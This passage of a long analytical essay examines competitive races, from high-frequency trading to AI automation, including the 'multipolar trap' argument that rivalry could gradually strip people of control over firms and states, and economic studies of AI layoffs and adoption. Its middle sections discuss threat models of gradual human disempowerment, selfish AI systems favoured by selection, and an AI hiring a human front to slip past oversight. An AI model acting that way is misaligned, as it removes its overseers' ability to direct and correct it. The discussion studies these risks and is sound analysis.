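The volume and time figures cover the 100 largest companies. In about 4% of races, the winning message reached the exchange slightly after the losing one and won only because of random delays inside the exchange's computers. No person could intervene at these speeds, since a blink takes at least a tenth of a second, or 100,000 millionths.

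Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the races cost any one investor only about 0.005% of the value traded, or £5 on a trade of £100,000, and they say ordinary households needn't worry about it. But they also estimate that ending the races would reduce investors' trading costs by 17%. The worldwide figure is less certain than the London ones because they had to extrapolate it, and their other estimates range from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion. It also measures the profit traders compete for, not how much the races waste. Profit that moves from one investor to another isn't lost to society, but the money spent on a slightly faster cable largely is.

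The London data also count against the idea that selection removes every laggard. Traders outside the top six stayed in business even though they rarely won races and being slow cost them money. They supplied 58% of the offers that others took in those races.

### Batch auctions

Budish and colleagues propose that exchanges collect orders for a short time, such as a tenth of a second, and then carry them out together at a single price. A lead of ten millionths of a second would then matter only if the news arrived in the last ten millionths of a second of the interval, which is one ten-thousandth of it. If the news arrived earlier, all the fast firms would get their orders in. They would have to outbid each other for the share offered at £10.00, which would push the price towards £10.02, and the firm that made the offer would usually have time to withdraw it. Firms would still use computers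 to trade, but they would compete on price instead of speed.

No firm would have to trust its rivals to slow down, because the exchange would apply the same rule to all of them. But the exchange has to be willing to adopt the rule. According to a summary by a16z crypto, a venture capital investor, of a talk by Budish, modern exchanges make their money from selling data and speed, not from trading fees. An exchange that ended the race would therefore give up some of its income. The firms that win the races also have good reason to oppose a change.

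A similar rule for loans might require all banks to release their offers at noon the next day, so that they compete on interest rates and a person has time to review the application.

### When a race is worth its cost

Races like these may also produce progress and lower prices, and Aquilina and colleagues agree that electronic trading has clearly been cheaper for investors than trading through people. But most of that saving seems to have come between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, before firms were competing over millionths of a second. Automation can therefore be good overall even if its latest steps are wasteful, so it makes more sense to judge a race one step at a time.

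Suppose each of n rivals pays c to take a step, and their customers gain b in total once all of them have taken it. The step is worthwhile overall if b is greater than n × c. But each rival instead considers whether it would lose more than c in business by staying behind.

Suppose five banks can each spend $4 million to answer borrowers in a day instead of two weeks. If borrowers gain $50 million in total from the faster service, the banks' combined spending of $20 million leaves banks and borrowers together $30 million better off. The banks can then spend another $4 million each to answer in an hour, but this is worth only $6 million to borrowers, so the second step leaves banks and borrowers together $14 million worse off. Yet if a bank that stayed behind would lose $5 million of business at either step, all five banks will take both.

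Lower prices count as a gain only if they come from lower costs. A bank that charges less because it has found a cheaper way to assess loans has made a real saving, but if it charges less by accepting a smaller profit, its borrowers gain mostly at its owners' expense. Delegation often reduces costs, so c may even be negative. In that case, rivalry spreads the saving faster.

The calculation also has to include what the banks give up. Suppose the first step, worth $30 million, leaves no loan officers who could take over if the AI systems failed. If there is a one-in-ten chance of a failure that would cost $300 million without those loan officers, the expected loss is $30 million, which cancels the gain.

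## The multipolar trap argument, premise by premise

A Red Queen race costs the rivals money, and it can also make them give up something they care about because keeping it slows them down. In a multipolar trap, competition makes every party give up something they all value, and none can stop on its own. Several writers on AI expect people to lose control of companies and governments in this way.

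### From rats to automated companies

In *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), the blogger Scott Alexander imagines rats arriving on an island full of food. They eat well and make art until there are ten thousand of them, the most the island can feed. Then one sect gives up art to spend more time looking for food. Its members are slightly more likely to survive than the artists, and over the generations the artists die out.

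According to Alexander, four things have kept human societies from going the same way. Societies have had spare resources, bodies have physical limits, people can coordinate, and companies and politicians win partly by pleasing customers and voters. A coffee plantation in Ethiopia has to grow coffee that Americans will buy and offer jobs that Ethiopians will take. If a robot picks coffee more cheaply, the plantation no longer needs to attract workers. Kulveit and colleagues made much the same point about AI a decade later.

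The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a future multipolar if several powers compete and none can dictate to the rest. As Kulveit and colleagues recount, he warned in 2002 that evolution could erode human values. In 2014 he described a civilisation that keeps growing but no longer contains anyone conscious, and compared it to a Disneyland with no children.

The AI researcher Andrew Critch wrote *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), a set of stories in which AI leads to human extinction without any single person or machine causing it. The process leading to extinction continues no matter who performs each part, as wars and economies do. In a 2023 version with Stuart Russell, companies automate to act faster. They then prefer to deal with other automated companies, which also respond faster, and eventually they no longer need people as workers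 or customers. In 2024 Critch put the chance of extinction through a gradual handover to AI at 50%, a personal estimate rather than the output of a model.

Dan Hendrycks applied the idea to AI systems themselves in 2023. He argued that evolution tends to favour selfish species, that it will probably favour selfish AI systems too, and that people might not survive as a result.

### Commons and races under one name

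Alexander's essay gives ten examples of traps that people or other living things fall into by competing. Some are overused commons and others are races.

| Example | What happens | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Fish farms on a lake | Each farm's waste fouls the water for all | Commons |
| Cancer | Cells multiply until they kill the body they live in | Commons |
| Rats on an island | Hungrier sects displace the others and eat all the nuts | Both |
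| Dollar auction | Bidders pay as much as $10 for a $1 note | Race |
| Arms race | Countries buy missiles to keep up with each other | Race |
| Houses near good schools | Families take second jobs and get the same houses | Race |
| Farming | Farming peoples displace hunter-gatherers | Race |
| Tax competition | Governments cut taxes to win businesses from each other | Mostly a race |
| Sweatshops | Factories hold down wages to undercut each other | Mostly a race, though customers pay less |
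| Prisoner's dilemma | Both players cheat | Either |

The lake example in Slate Star Codex's *[REPOST] The Non-Libertarian FAQ* (2017) shows most clearly how a commons case works. A thousand fish farms each earn $1,000 a month in clean water, and every farm that releases its waste lowers the earnings of all thousand by $1. A filter that stops the waste costs $300 a month, so each farm earns $700 if everyone filters. A farmer called Steve then switches off his filter and earns $999, while the others earn $699 each. He gains $299 a month, and the others lose $999 between them. The others copy him, and if all of them do, nobody earns anything.

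Steve would save the same $299 even if he did no better than his neighbours, and they suffer because the water is dirtier. In the arms race, by contrast, a country is in danger because its rival has more missiles.

Alexander's general description of a trap fits both arms races and commons depletion. He writes that everyone ends up in about the same relative position as before but worse off in absolute terms. This is true of both the fish farmers and the armies, because equal changes don't alter anyone's share. One of his opening examples is neither a commons nor a race. He imagines a country where everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and help kill anyone who refuses. No one gains by taking more shocks than their neighbours. People obey because they expect everyone else to enforce the rule.

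So calling AI delegation a multipolar trap doesn't show whether it needs a limit on the total, as the lake does, or matching limits for rivals.

### The argument in five premises

Applied to AI, the argument has five premises.

1. Firms and states are better off when they outperform their rivals.
2. Delegating more to AI systems improves performance.
3. Keeping people in charge costs performance.
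4. Those who fall behind lose resources or disappear.
5. No one can make all the rivals hold back.

If all five premises hold, competition eliminates human control. The blogger thezvi argues in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that every person, company and government will have to take humans out of its decisions or lose to others that do. This can happen even if nobody misuses the AI systems and the systems never disobey anyone.

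This version describes a race. The example of Steve's lake doesn't depend on a reward for outperforming others or a threat of bankruptcy, because a farm profits from switching off its filter even if no farm ever closes.

### Relative rewards and the gains from delegation

Firms compete for customers and states for territory, so some of their gains depend on rank. But a shipping company that cuts its fuel bill keeps the saving whether or not its rivals cut theirs. In a market that doubles in size, a firm whose share falls from 20% to 15% still sells 50% more than before. Where rewards depend little on rank, a firm can delegate as much as it likes and then stop. It may still delegate more than is good for everyone else, but the race would not be the cause.

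The gains from delegation are easier to accept. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to choose investments, manage supply chains and respond to markets better and faster than people, and the systems don't tire or need years of training. The premise is weaker on how performance is judged. The AI researcher Paul Christiano warned in 2019 that machine learning would make people better at getting what they can measure. A bank's lending speed, for example, is visible long before its bad loans are. This problem hardly slows the race, because customers and investors rely on the same early figures.

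### What human control costs

Human judgement pays for itself as long as people catch enough mistakes. Suppose an AI system wrongly approves one loan application in 100, each mistake costs the bank $20,000, and a loan officer would catch half of them. Reviewing an application costs $50 and saves $100 on average, so the bank keeps its loan officers. If the system improves until it makes one mistake in 500 applications, a review saves only $20 on average, so the bank loses money by paying for reviews.

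The bank could then review only the doubtful cases. If the system can pick out the tenth of applications that contains 80% of its mistakes, reviewing that tenth costs $5 per application received and saves $16. But at one mistake in 2,000, the saving falls to $4, which is less than the review costs. Human review may therefore continue for a long time where AI mistakes are expensive, but its value shrinks as the systems improve.

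However, checking decisions is only one way of being in charge. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a blog post replying to Kulveit and colleagues, points out that an owner could let AI systems earn as much money as possible without checking anything they do, and still keep the money. People would then do almost no work and make almost no decisions, but the AI systems' decisions could still serve them. The post also suggests that refusing to hand decisions to well-aligned AI (AI that reliably does what people want) could be a grave mistake, because people are often selfish and incompetent.

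thezvi doubts that ownership would mean much for long. An AI system pursues a goal best if its owner leaves it free to gather resources and act without asking, so owners who want results will set their systems free and soon stop understanding what they do. This is a good reason to expect owners to give up supervision. It is a weaker reason to expect them to give up the profits, since a company gains no advantage over its rivals by letting its AI systems keep the money. The premise is plausible if control means approving each decision, and much less so if it means choosing the goal and owning the proceeds.

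### What happens to those who fall behind

The rats that make art die out because the island has no food to spare. Companies often have money to spare. If human review costs 2% of revenue, a firm in a crowded market with a 1% profit margin would start losing money, while a firm with a valuable patent and a 20% margin would still make 18%. The second firm's shareholders might replace its managers to recover the 2%, but the firm would survive.

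States can survive falling even further behind. Conquest has eliminated very few of them since 1945, and North Korea has lasted for decades despite being far poorer than South Korea. Alexander estimates that large countries spend from 5% to 30% of their budgets on defence. If falling behind were usually fatal, the countries at 5% would probably not have survived, though some of them rely on stronger allies.

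A country can lose influence without disappearing. Suppose two countries start with equal wealth, and one grows by 3% a year because it keeps people in charge while the other grows by 10%. After 20 years the slower country is 1.8 times as rich as it was, but its share of their combined wealth has fallen from 50% to 21%. Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar possibility for humanity as a whole, which they call relative disempowerment, where people could grow richer while AI systems direct more and more of the economy. If losing resources only means having a smaller share of them, the premise doesn't require bankruptcies or conquests. But that reading also weakens the conclusion, because a country with 21% of the wealth can still decide how to run its own affairs.

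Alexander accepts that selection is mild now. He compares modern people to sea creatures that have found a dead whale on the ocean floor and for a while have more food than they can eat. He expects technology to end this abundance, partly because a program can copy itself far faster than people can have children. This forecast concerns competition among future machines, and today's firms and states provide little evidence for or against it.

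Selection could work faster on the AI systems that concern Hendrycks than on companies. A company may last a century and replace its AI systems every year, so the systems go through far more rounds of selection. But people choose which systems to keep, at least for now, and they favour AI that pleases its buyers. Selfish behaviour would spread only if it helped to sell the product or if buyers failed to notice it.

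### Who could bind everyone

On the lake, Steve's best move is to declare himself king and punish anyone who doesn't use a filter. Alexander thinks governments get people out of traps in the same way, by combining rules with the power to enforce them. Companies in the same country are already subject to a government with that power. If a law required every bank to have a person approve large loans, no bank would lose customers to a domestic rival by obeying it. The last premise, as stated, is therefore false for these companies, though a government might not pass such a law or be able to enforce it.

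Enforcement would be difficult. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to look for ways around any rule that costs them a lot. thezvi adds that an AI system could hire a person as its front, and that human overseers will approve whatever the system proposes if they know it makes better decisions than they do, because those who argue and cause delays risk losing their jobs. thezvi also thinks it would be harder to stop everyone from using powerful AI than to stop a few companies from developing it.

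People might hold back without a law if they cared a little about one another. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* suggests assuming that people are 95% selfish instead of 100%. If that means Steve values a dollar of someone else's money at five cents, it isn't enough on the lake. Switching off his filter gains him $299 and costs the others $999, which would trouble him only as much as losing $50. He would have to value their dollars at about 30 cents to leave it on. A little goodwill has more effect when it leads people to shun cheats, as Alexander says students can do to classmates who cheat in exams.

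The economist Tyler Cowen hopes that rivalry among AI systems will keep people safe. In a response that thezvi quotes, he doubts that systems in China and America would collude against people, and expects checks and balances to last. thezvi replies that the argument doesn't assume collusion, and that the checks and balances among humans don't protect monkeys. Cowen's point does count against a takeover by a single AI system, but the multipolar trap consists of competition among many systems.

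### A few dozen people with good advice

The main objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is based on the fact that a small group can make a deal without a world government to bind states. A few countries, chiefly the United States and China, and a few companies lead in AI, and the post estimates that dozens of people control them. If these people have well-aligned AI, they can also have truthful, superhumanly intelligent advisers to warn them when they are about to lose control. The post argues that there is no apparent reason for them to keep competing until that happens.

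They would also deal with each other repeatedly, as the two herders would if they shared a meadow for many seasons. Each herder earns 10 a season when both hold back. If every season has a 90% chance of leading to another, lasting restraint earns each herder 10 ÷ 0.1 = 100 on average. A herder who cheats earns 11 once, then nothing if the other overgrazes from then on. Restraint is therefore better, unless cheating once could win the whole meadow for good. A state that expected a short lead in AI to give it permanent dominance might believe it was in that position.

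The post roughly estimates that everyone losing control despite well-aligned AI is a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power among people or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. It adds that a gradual loss of control leaves time to respond as problems appear.

This is a strong objection to the claim that all people would lose control, but a much weaker one to the claim that most would. The post accepts that citizens whose work has lost its value could lose their influence while a few owners and officials keep theirs. Those owners and officials could agree to stop a race that was hurting them, but they would have little reason to stop one that hurt only other people.

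The post also presents the strongest case against its own view. There might be about 20 leading AI companies, several rival groups of countries, and hundreds of senior staff and officials with a say. If each party independently has a 95% chance of keeping an agreement, the chance that all of them keep it is 81% with four parties and 36% with twenty. Some would refuse to deal with people they despise. Others might justify what they are doing by adopting new beliefs, such as that AI systems are humanity's rightful heirs. The post calls this story coherent but unlikely, partly because large cultural changes often happen as older generations die, and people might now live much longer. One commenter replies that old people mostly lose their influence well before they die.

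Good advice also has to reach people who will act on it. Commenters note that political leaders regularly appoint bad advisers. AI companies might find that customers prefer flattery to unwelcome truths, and might come to believe their own products' output. According to the post, however, the companies' employees would have strong reasons to want truthful AI and could run it internally. That seems right for the companies, but it helps a president less.

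A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* questions whether leaders are really in control even now, and suggests that they often serve the institutions they appear to run. Britain's tax office still collects money in the king's name, as its predecessors did in the 13th century, but the king no longer has any real say in how the government spends it. A reader's comment on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* also says that people close to AI development partly deceive themselves about how much control they have.

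The example of the king is weaker than it looks. As another commenter objects, British kings didn't lose their power without noticing. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I and later drove out James II. After French revolutionaries beheaded Louis XVI, British kings gave up the rest of their power more willingly. The English aristocracy is a better example. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours Podcast, David Duvenaud, another co-author, pointed out that the aristocrats owned the land, had political connections and could see the Industrial Revolution happening, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth. But they didn't lose everything, and they didn't have superhuman advisers to help them invest.

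Another reply is that even a leader who gets good advice and listens to it might knowingly choose to be rich and powerful for a hundred years and let an AI system take over afterwards. A truthful adviser would explain the bargain but couldn't make the leader care about the following century. Each leader who accepts such a bargain gains power in the short run, which puts pressure on more patient rivals to do the same. The strength of that pressure depends on how badly the patient rivals would fare if they refused, and therefore on how strong selection is.

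The objection also depends on well-aligned AI being built and used. The same commenter expects the safest systems to perform much worse than less safe ones. Competition could then stop companies from using well-aligned AI even after someone had learned how to build it, and the leaders would be taking advice from less safe systems.

Even well-advised leaders who want a deal may fail to agree on its terms, because there is often no obviously correct way to divide the gains. For example, mutual restraint might save two states a total of $100 billion. If one insists on $70 billion of that and the other won't accept less than $50 billion, they will keep racing.

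## Firms automating against one another

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, use a mathematical model to calculate how many jobs rival firms would hand over to AI and how many of those would be too many, which the multipolar trap argument leaves open. In the model, firms replace workers with AI, and those workers then buy less of what the firms sell. Every firm foresees this, yet they all automate so much that their own profits suffer. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call this an arms race, but in the basic version of the model, the firms deplete shared customer demand much as boats deplete a shared fishing ground. They compete for position only when AI also raises output.

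### Ten firms with the same customers

Suppose an industry has ten firms, each with 100 workers who earn $100,000 a year. AI can do any of these jobs for $30,000, so replacing a worker saves $70,000. Each firm automates its easiest jobs first, so fitting the AI into its work costs $1,000 for the first job, $2,000 for the second and so on, up to $100,000 for the hundredth.

Laid-off workers recover 30% of their lost pay from new jobs or benefits, so each has $70,000 less to spend, which happens to equal the firm's saving. Workers spend half their income on the industry's products, so each layoff costs the industry $35,000 in sales. The ten firms share sales equally, so the firm that made the layoff loses only $3,500, while its nine rivals together lose $31,500. The rivals' loss is called a demand externality.

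A firm acting alone weighs the $70,000 it saves by automating a job against the $3,500 it loses in its own sales. It therefore keeps automating until the next job would cost $66,500 to automate, which happens at about 66.5 jobs. If the ten firms decided together, they would count the full $35,000 in sales lost across all of them and stop at 35 jobs.

The general formula uses s for the saving per job, ℓ for the sales the industry loses per job, N for the number of firms and k for how steeply the cost of fitting in AI rises. If a firm automates a share α of its jobs and the average share across all firms is ᾱ, its profit per job is

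a constant + s × α − ℓ × ᾱ − k × α²/2.

When one firm raises its own α, the average rises by only 1/N as much. Its profit is therefore highest at

α = (s − ℓ/N)/k.

When all the firms raise α together, the average rises just as much as α does, so their joint profit is highest at

α = (s − ℓ)/k.

Subtracting the second from the first gives the excess automation:

ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k.

The example sets a worker's yearly pay at 1, with s = 0.7, ℓ = 0.35 and k = 1. The firms automate 0.665 of their jobs when 0.35 would be best for them jointly, so the excess is 0.315. A monopolist would have no excess because it would bear the whole loss of sales. Two firms would each automate 17.5 jobs too many, and a very large number of firms almost 35 each. The formulas hold only when both shares lie between 0 and 1.

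This basic version doesn't meet the main criterion for a positional competition, because the industry's total sales change when all firms cut back equally on automation. If each of the ten firms automates 35 jobs instead of 66.5, yearly sales rise from $126.7 million to $137.8 million, assuming that customers from outside the industry spend a fixed $100 million. Firms also can't take sales from one another, since the model always divides sales equally. But the model also lacks the slowly regrowing stock of a depleted commons, because spending recovers as soon as workers are paid again. It most closely resembles the case of the two boats that got in each other's way during a single season.

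The formula for how many jobs a firm automates when it decides on its own doesn't include its rivals' choices. The firm automates 66.5 jobs whether the others automate all their jobs or none, just as each herder overgrazed whatever the other did. "Arms race" is therefore a misleading name for the basic version, in which no firm reacts to another.

### When AI also raises output

Now suppose AI produces φ units of output in a job where a worker produces one. All the firms sell at the same price, so each firm's sales depend on its share of the industry's output. If a firm produces Y, the industry as a whole produces Z, and customers spend D in total, the firm sells

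(Y/Z) × D.

Each firm's market share follows the contest formula from earlier, with output in place of spending. A firm that automates more than its rivals produces more and takes some of their sales, which is called the market-share effect. The effect cancels out when all the firms automate equally, because each then has the same share of output as before.

With all firms starting level, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas calculate that a small increase in a firm's automation changes its sales per job at the rate

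−ℓ/N + D(φ − 1)(N − 1) / (N²[1 + (φ − 1)α]).

The first term is the firm's own part of the lost demand. The second is the market-share effect, which is zero if φ is 1 or if there is only one firm. (The formula counts each firm's workforce as 1, so D is in units of a $10 million payroll.)

If AI produces 20% more than a worker, φ is 1.2. Customers spend D = 15 − 3.5α, and the firms settle where

α = 0.665 + 0.018 × (15 − 3.5α)/(1 + 0.2α).

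The solution is α = 0.85. The jointly best share is still 0.35, because total sales depend on how much money customers have, and extra output only lowers the price. Each firm therefore automates 50 jobs too many. The demand externality accounts for 31.5 of these, and competition for position accounts for the other 18.5.

The table shows what the market-share effect does to a firm's yearly profit. Before anyone automated, each firm earned $5 million.

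| Jobs automated | Profit if AI produces as much as a worker | Profit if AI produces 20% more |
|---|---|---|
| All firms automate 35 | $5.6 million | $5.6 million |
| One firm goes on to 66.5 (or 85 with the better AI), the rest stay at 35 | $6.1 million for that firm | $7.1 million for that firm |
| All firms go on to 66.5 (or 85) | $5.1 million | $4.4 million |
| One firm stays at 35, the rest go on | $4.6 million for that firm | $3.1 million for that firm |

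The better AI leaves the firms with less profit than they had before any of them automated. It also makes it more expensive for a firm to hold back alone, since that firm loses sales to its rivals and is still hurt by their layoffs.

Competition for market share causes more of the excess automation as AI improves. If AI produced 40% more than a worker, each firm would automate about 97 jobs, and this competition would cause almost half of the excess. Firms would also automate more if customers were richer, because there would be more sales to compete for. If outsiders spent $200 million instead of $100 million, firms using AI that produces 20% more than a worker would automate about 99 jobs instead of 85. A universal basic income, which the model treats as extra outside spending, has no effect on automation in the basic version but would increase it in this one.

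A tax on automated jobs can correct excess automation only if it covers both the demand externality and the market-share effect. In the example, the tax would have to be $31,500 per job without the market-share effect and about $54,700 with it.

### How much the model can bear

The size of the demand externality depends heavily on how much workers spend on their own industry's products. In the example they spend half their income on them, which is plausible only if the industry makes up a large part of the economy. If they spent 1%, each firm would over-automate by less than one job. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that looking at a single industry understates the problem, since laid-off workers also buy less from every other industry. This is true of the harm to the economy, but most of the lost sales would then fall on firms outside the industry, so the rivals within it would gain little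 by agreeing to automate less.

The model also measures welfare in money rather than goods. In the basic version, firms produce the same amount however many jobs they automate, so lost demand only lowers the price. Increasing the number of automated jobs from 35 to 66.5 lowers the price by 8%, and customers as a group get the same amount of goods for less money. With the AI that produces 20% more, going from 35 automated jobs to 85 gives customers 9% more goods at a 20% lower price. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that their measure of welfare understates the benefit of more productive AI. The lost profit is therefore not all waste, though workers who lose most of their income may still be much worse off.

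Because all the firms in the model are identical, their gains in market share cancel out. A real firm with better data or better managers might keep the customers it won, and a weak one might close. The model therefore shows how much rivals would waste if they stayed level, but it does not show whether they would stay level.

The model also covers only one period, although displaced workers may take years to find new jobs. If they eventually found better-paid ones, the result would be reversed, and firms would automate too little. For example, if workers ended up earning 20% more than before, each layoff would increase the industry's sales, but the firm responsible would get only a tenth of the increase. The ten firms would each automate 71 jobs when 80 would be best. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think such a rise in pay is unlikely, because workers who lost their jobs in the past have usually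 suffered large and lasting falls in income.

Some other objections matter less. The basic version assumes that owners spend nothing on the industry's products, but even if they spent half their profits on those products, each firm would still automate about 29 jobs too many. Lower wages would make automation less attractive, but each firm would still ignore most of the sales other firms lose because of its layoffs.

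If firms were falling into this trap, profits would fall while firms laid off large numbers of workers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas point to layoffs such as those at the payments company Block, which cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026, but they accept that layoffs have not yet reached the scale their test requires. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that 66% of firms used AI to help with tasks and only 2% reported cutting staff because of it, although employment tended to fall at firms that had built AI more deeply into their operations. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and nine in ten said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms in the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI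 to cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years. If the affected workers replaced 30% of their lost pay, total pay would fall by about 0.5%, too little to show clearly in most firms' sales.

### Do firms adopt AI because their rivals do?

In Tech.co's *Study*, a survey of more than 1,000 executives and managers, 58% of businesses that used AI said they had started because of pressure from competitors. These answers are weak evidence that competition drove adoption, since pressure from rivals is an easy explanation to give for a decision made for several reasons.

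A better method is to change what firms believe about their rivals and see whether their plans change. Baumann, Cullen and colleagues did this in late 2025 with 3,316 firms in twelve European Union countries (*Innovation without borders*). They asked each firm what share of firms of about the same size in its sector had invested in AI. On average, the firms guessed 14 percentage points too low for their own country and 7 points too low for Germany, France and Italy. Half of the firms, chosen at random, then learned the true figures. These firms planned to devote 10.1% of their investment over the next year to AI, compared with 8.3% among the rest.

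Firms raised AI's share of their own investment by 0.57 percentage points for each percentage point increase in the share of similar domestic firms they expected to invest in AI. Expecting more foreign firms to invest in AI made no clear difference. This looks like rivalry, because most firms compete mainly with others in their own country.

But domestic firms are also more useful to learn from. A Portuguese hotel that learns many other Portuguese hotels are buying AI may conclude that the technology works in Portuguese hotels, even if none of them competes for its guests. Baumann and colleagues tried to separate learning from rivalry by comparing markets, since a monopolist can learn from other firms but has no rivals to fear. Firms responded more strongly where the domestic market was divided among more competitors, which supports the rivalry explanation. The researchers call this evidence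 only suggestive, and the experiment measured plans rather than spending.

An earlier experiment gave a different result. Cullen, Faia and colleagues (2025), in *The Innovation Race*, told half of about 3,000 Italian firms how many of their competitors already used AI and robots. The news had no significant effect on their plans for AI, although the experiment could have missed a modest one. Cullen and colleagues suggest that AI may have been too new and experimental for such news to change many firms' plans. The news did affect plans for robots, which 44.3% of the informed firms planned to use by 2027, compared with 37.6% of the others, according to UCLA Anderson Review, which attributes the difference to fear of falling behind. Yet the effect was, if anything, larger among firms with little competition, which suggests that firms were also learning from the news.

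Even clear proof that firms copy their rivals wouldn't confirm the layoff model, which doesn't predict copying. In its basic version, a firm's choice doesn't depend on what its rivals do. If AI produces 20% more, a firm should automate slightly less if its rivals automate more, because extra output wins fewer sales when rivals also produce more. With the same numbers, it would automate about 89 jobs if its rivals automated 35, but only 85 if they automated 85. If the European firms were reacting to competition, they must have feared something the model leaves out, such as losing customers for good.

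Firms may copy one another because they have learned that AI saves money, and they may all end up better off, so copying doesn't prove that a competition is positional. A better sign would be that firms wanted a limit on everyone, including themselves. Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues studied a similar problem among parents, based on the idea that competition can spread a technology even if most of its users would rather ban it for everyone. They asked about 2,000 parents in the United States, Canada and Britain how much they would pay for a three-month AI subscription for their teenager. Parents would pay over 60% more if they believed that 80% of other teenagers used AI than if they believed 20% did. Managers could answer similar questions about what AI is worth to their firm when rivals have it and when nobody does.

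A firm's market value is a poor guide to whether AI gives it an advantage. According to *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026), large American companies that use more AI tend to have a higher market value relative to their assets, but most of this link disappears after accounting for lasting differences between companies and changes from year to year. So highly valued companies may simply be more likely to adopt AI.

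### More code, but not more users

If the gains from AI cancel out, firms should produce more without winning more customers in total. Software is a good place to test this because programmers adopted AI early and leave detailed records of their work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier.

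| What developers produced | Increase after adopting all types of AI coding tool |
|---|---|
| Saved changes to code | 180% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Finished releases | 30% |

This drop from 180% to 30% doesn't depend on rivals, though it may look like effort that cancels out. Demirer and colleagues explain it by the steps people still have to do. Suppose writing the code for a release takes four days, and reviewing and testing it takes six. If AI makes the writing ten times as fast, the release still takes 6.4 days, whether or not the programmer has competitors.

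Their evidence from app stores is more relevant to competition for position. The number of new apps rose in three of the four marketplaces they studied, sharply in Apple's App Store and in Google's store for Chrome browser extensions. Yet the total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by downloads or ratings, did not rise. If people have only so much time for new apps, developers may be dividing a fixed amount of use among more apps. For example, if 100 new apps used to attract a million users between them and 130 do so now, the average has fallen from 10,000 users per app to about 7,700.

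Demirer and colleagues offer two other explanations. The additional apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them. Their figures cover only new apps, so they can't show whether older ones lost users. The figures also exclude software that companies make for themselves or sell to other businesses.

Other markets show some signs of displacement. Demirer and colleagues cite Goldberg and Lam (2026), who studied a website that sells stock images and found that AI greatly increased the number of new pictures, while established sellers did worse. They also cite Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), who found that AI tripled the number of new books released on Amazon between 2022 and 2025, while average quality fell. The established image sellers' losses are consistent with a positional externality, but also with ordinary competition in which buyers get cheaper or better pictures.

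### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers the work of 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of pull requests (proposed changes to the code) that each engineer completed.

The company reached its target after ten months. Active developers went from 21 pull requests a month to 44, and the changes became larger, so they weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces. AI caused only part of this increase. He and colleagues compared developers with their coworkers in the same month and estimated that AI had raised output by about 46%.

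| | Before the target or early in the rollout | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests that AI reviewed | About 19% | About 84% |
| Monthly spending on the main AI tool per developer | $42 | $856 |

The number of pull requests per human reviewer doubled, and reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, which is evidence against a sudden fall in quality. But faults that make code harder to maintain can take much longer to appear.

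A company in a positional race would accept a larger AI bill and fewer human checks to keep its place. If it doubled its output and its rivals did the same, it might end up with only the customers it had before. Or all the companies' customers might get better software. The study can't show which happened, because it has no data on rivals, sales or the value of the additional code.

### Job applications that all look good

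Job applications come closer to a contest for a fixed prize, because an employer with one job to fill hires one applicant however good the cover letters are. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studies programmers who bid for small contracts on the website Freelancer.com, submitting a short letter with each bid. The bidders are individuals, but they compete for contracts much as small firms do.

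Before AI could write cover letters, a letter tailored to the job one standard deviation better than average raised a programmer's chance of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $26. Good letters took effort, and programmers who made that effort were also more likely to complete the job. After AI writing tools spread, employers gave much less weight to tailored letters, and the letters stopped predicting who would do the job well.

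The advantage of a good letter largely disappeared once anyone could produce one. This resembles Frank's example of job candidates who all buy better suits, except that his candidates ended up with the same chances as before. On Freelancer.com, employers had learned something useful from the letters, and losing that information could change who gets hired.

Galdin and Silbert estimated this effect by simulating the market as it was before AI, but without the letters. The most able fifth of programmers won 19% fewer jobs, and the least able fifth won 14% more. Able programmers tended to charge more, so they did worse when employers had little except price to judge them by. Average pay fell by 5%, but the number of jobs filled fell by only 1.5%, so most of the jobs that able programmers lost went to someone else, as in a contest for a nearly fixed prize.

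The simulation also shows that AI can reduce the effort of competing without making the competitors better off. Programmers no longer spent time on letters, yet as a group they were 4% worse off, mainly because they had to compete harder on price. Employers gained less than 1%. Galdin and Silbert did not observe this market, in which letters are worthless, and their figures exclude any improvement AI makes to the programmers' work.

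A second study of Freelancer.com, *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025), also found that AI made cover letters less informative, and that employers began to give them less weight within six months. It suggests that AI could do more harm in markets where employers have fewer other reliable signs of ability. But Galdin and Silbert found that the other information on Freelancer.com, including programmers' reputations on the site, explained only about 3% of differences in ability.

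## Races that use up something shared

Programmers on Freelancer.com competed for a nearly fixed number of contracts, and in doing so they eroded the information that employers relied on in a good cover letter. A race for position can use up a shared resource in this way, but the race and the depletion are separate problems, and solving one may not solve the other. The halibut fishery off Alaska had both problems, and its managers dealt with them decades apart.

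### The fishing derby

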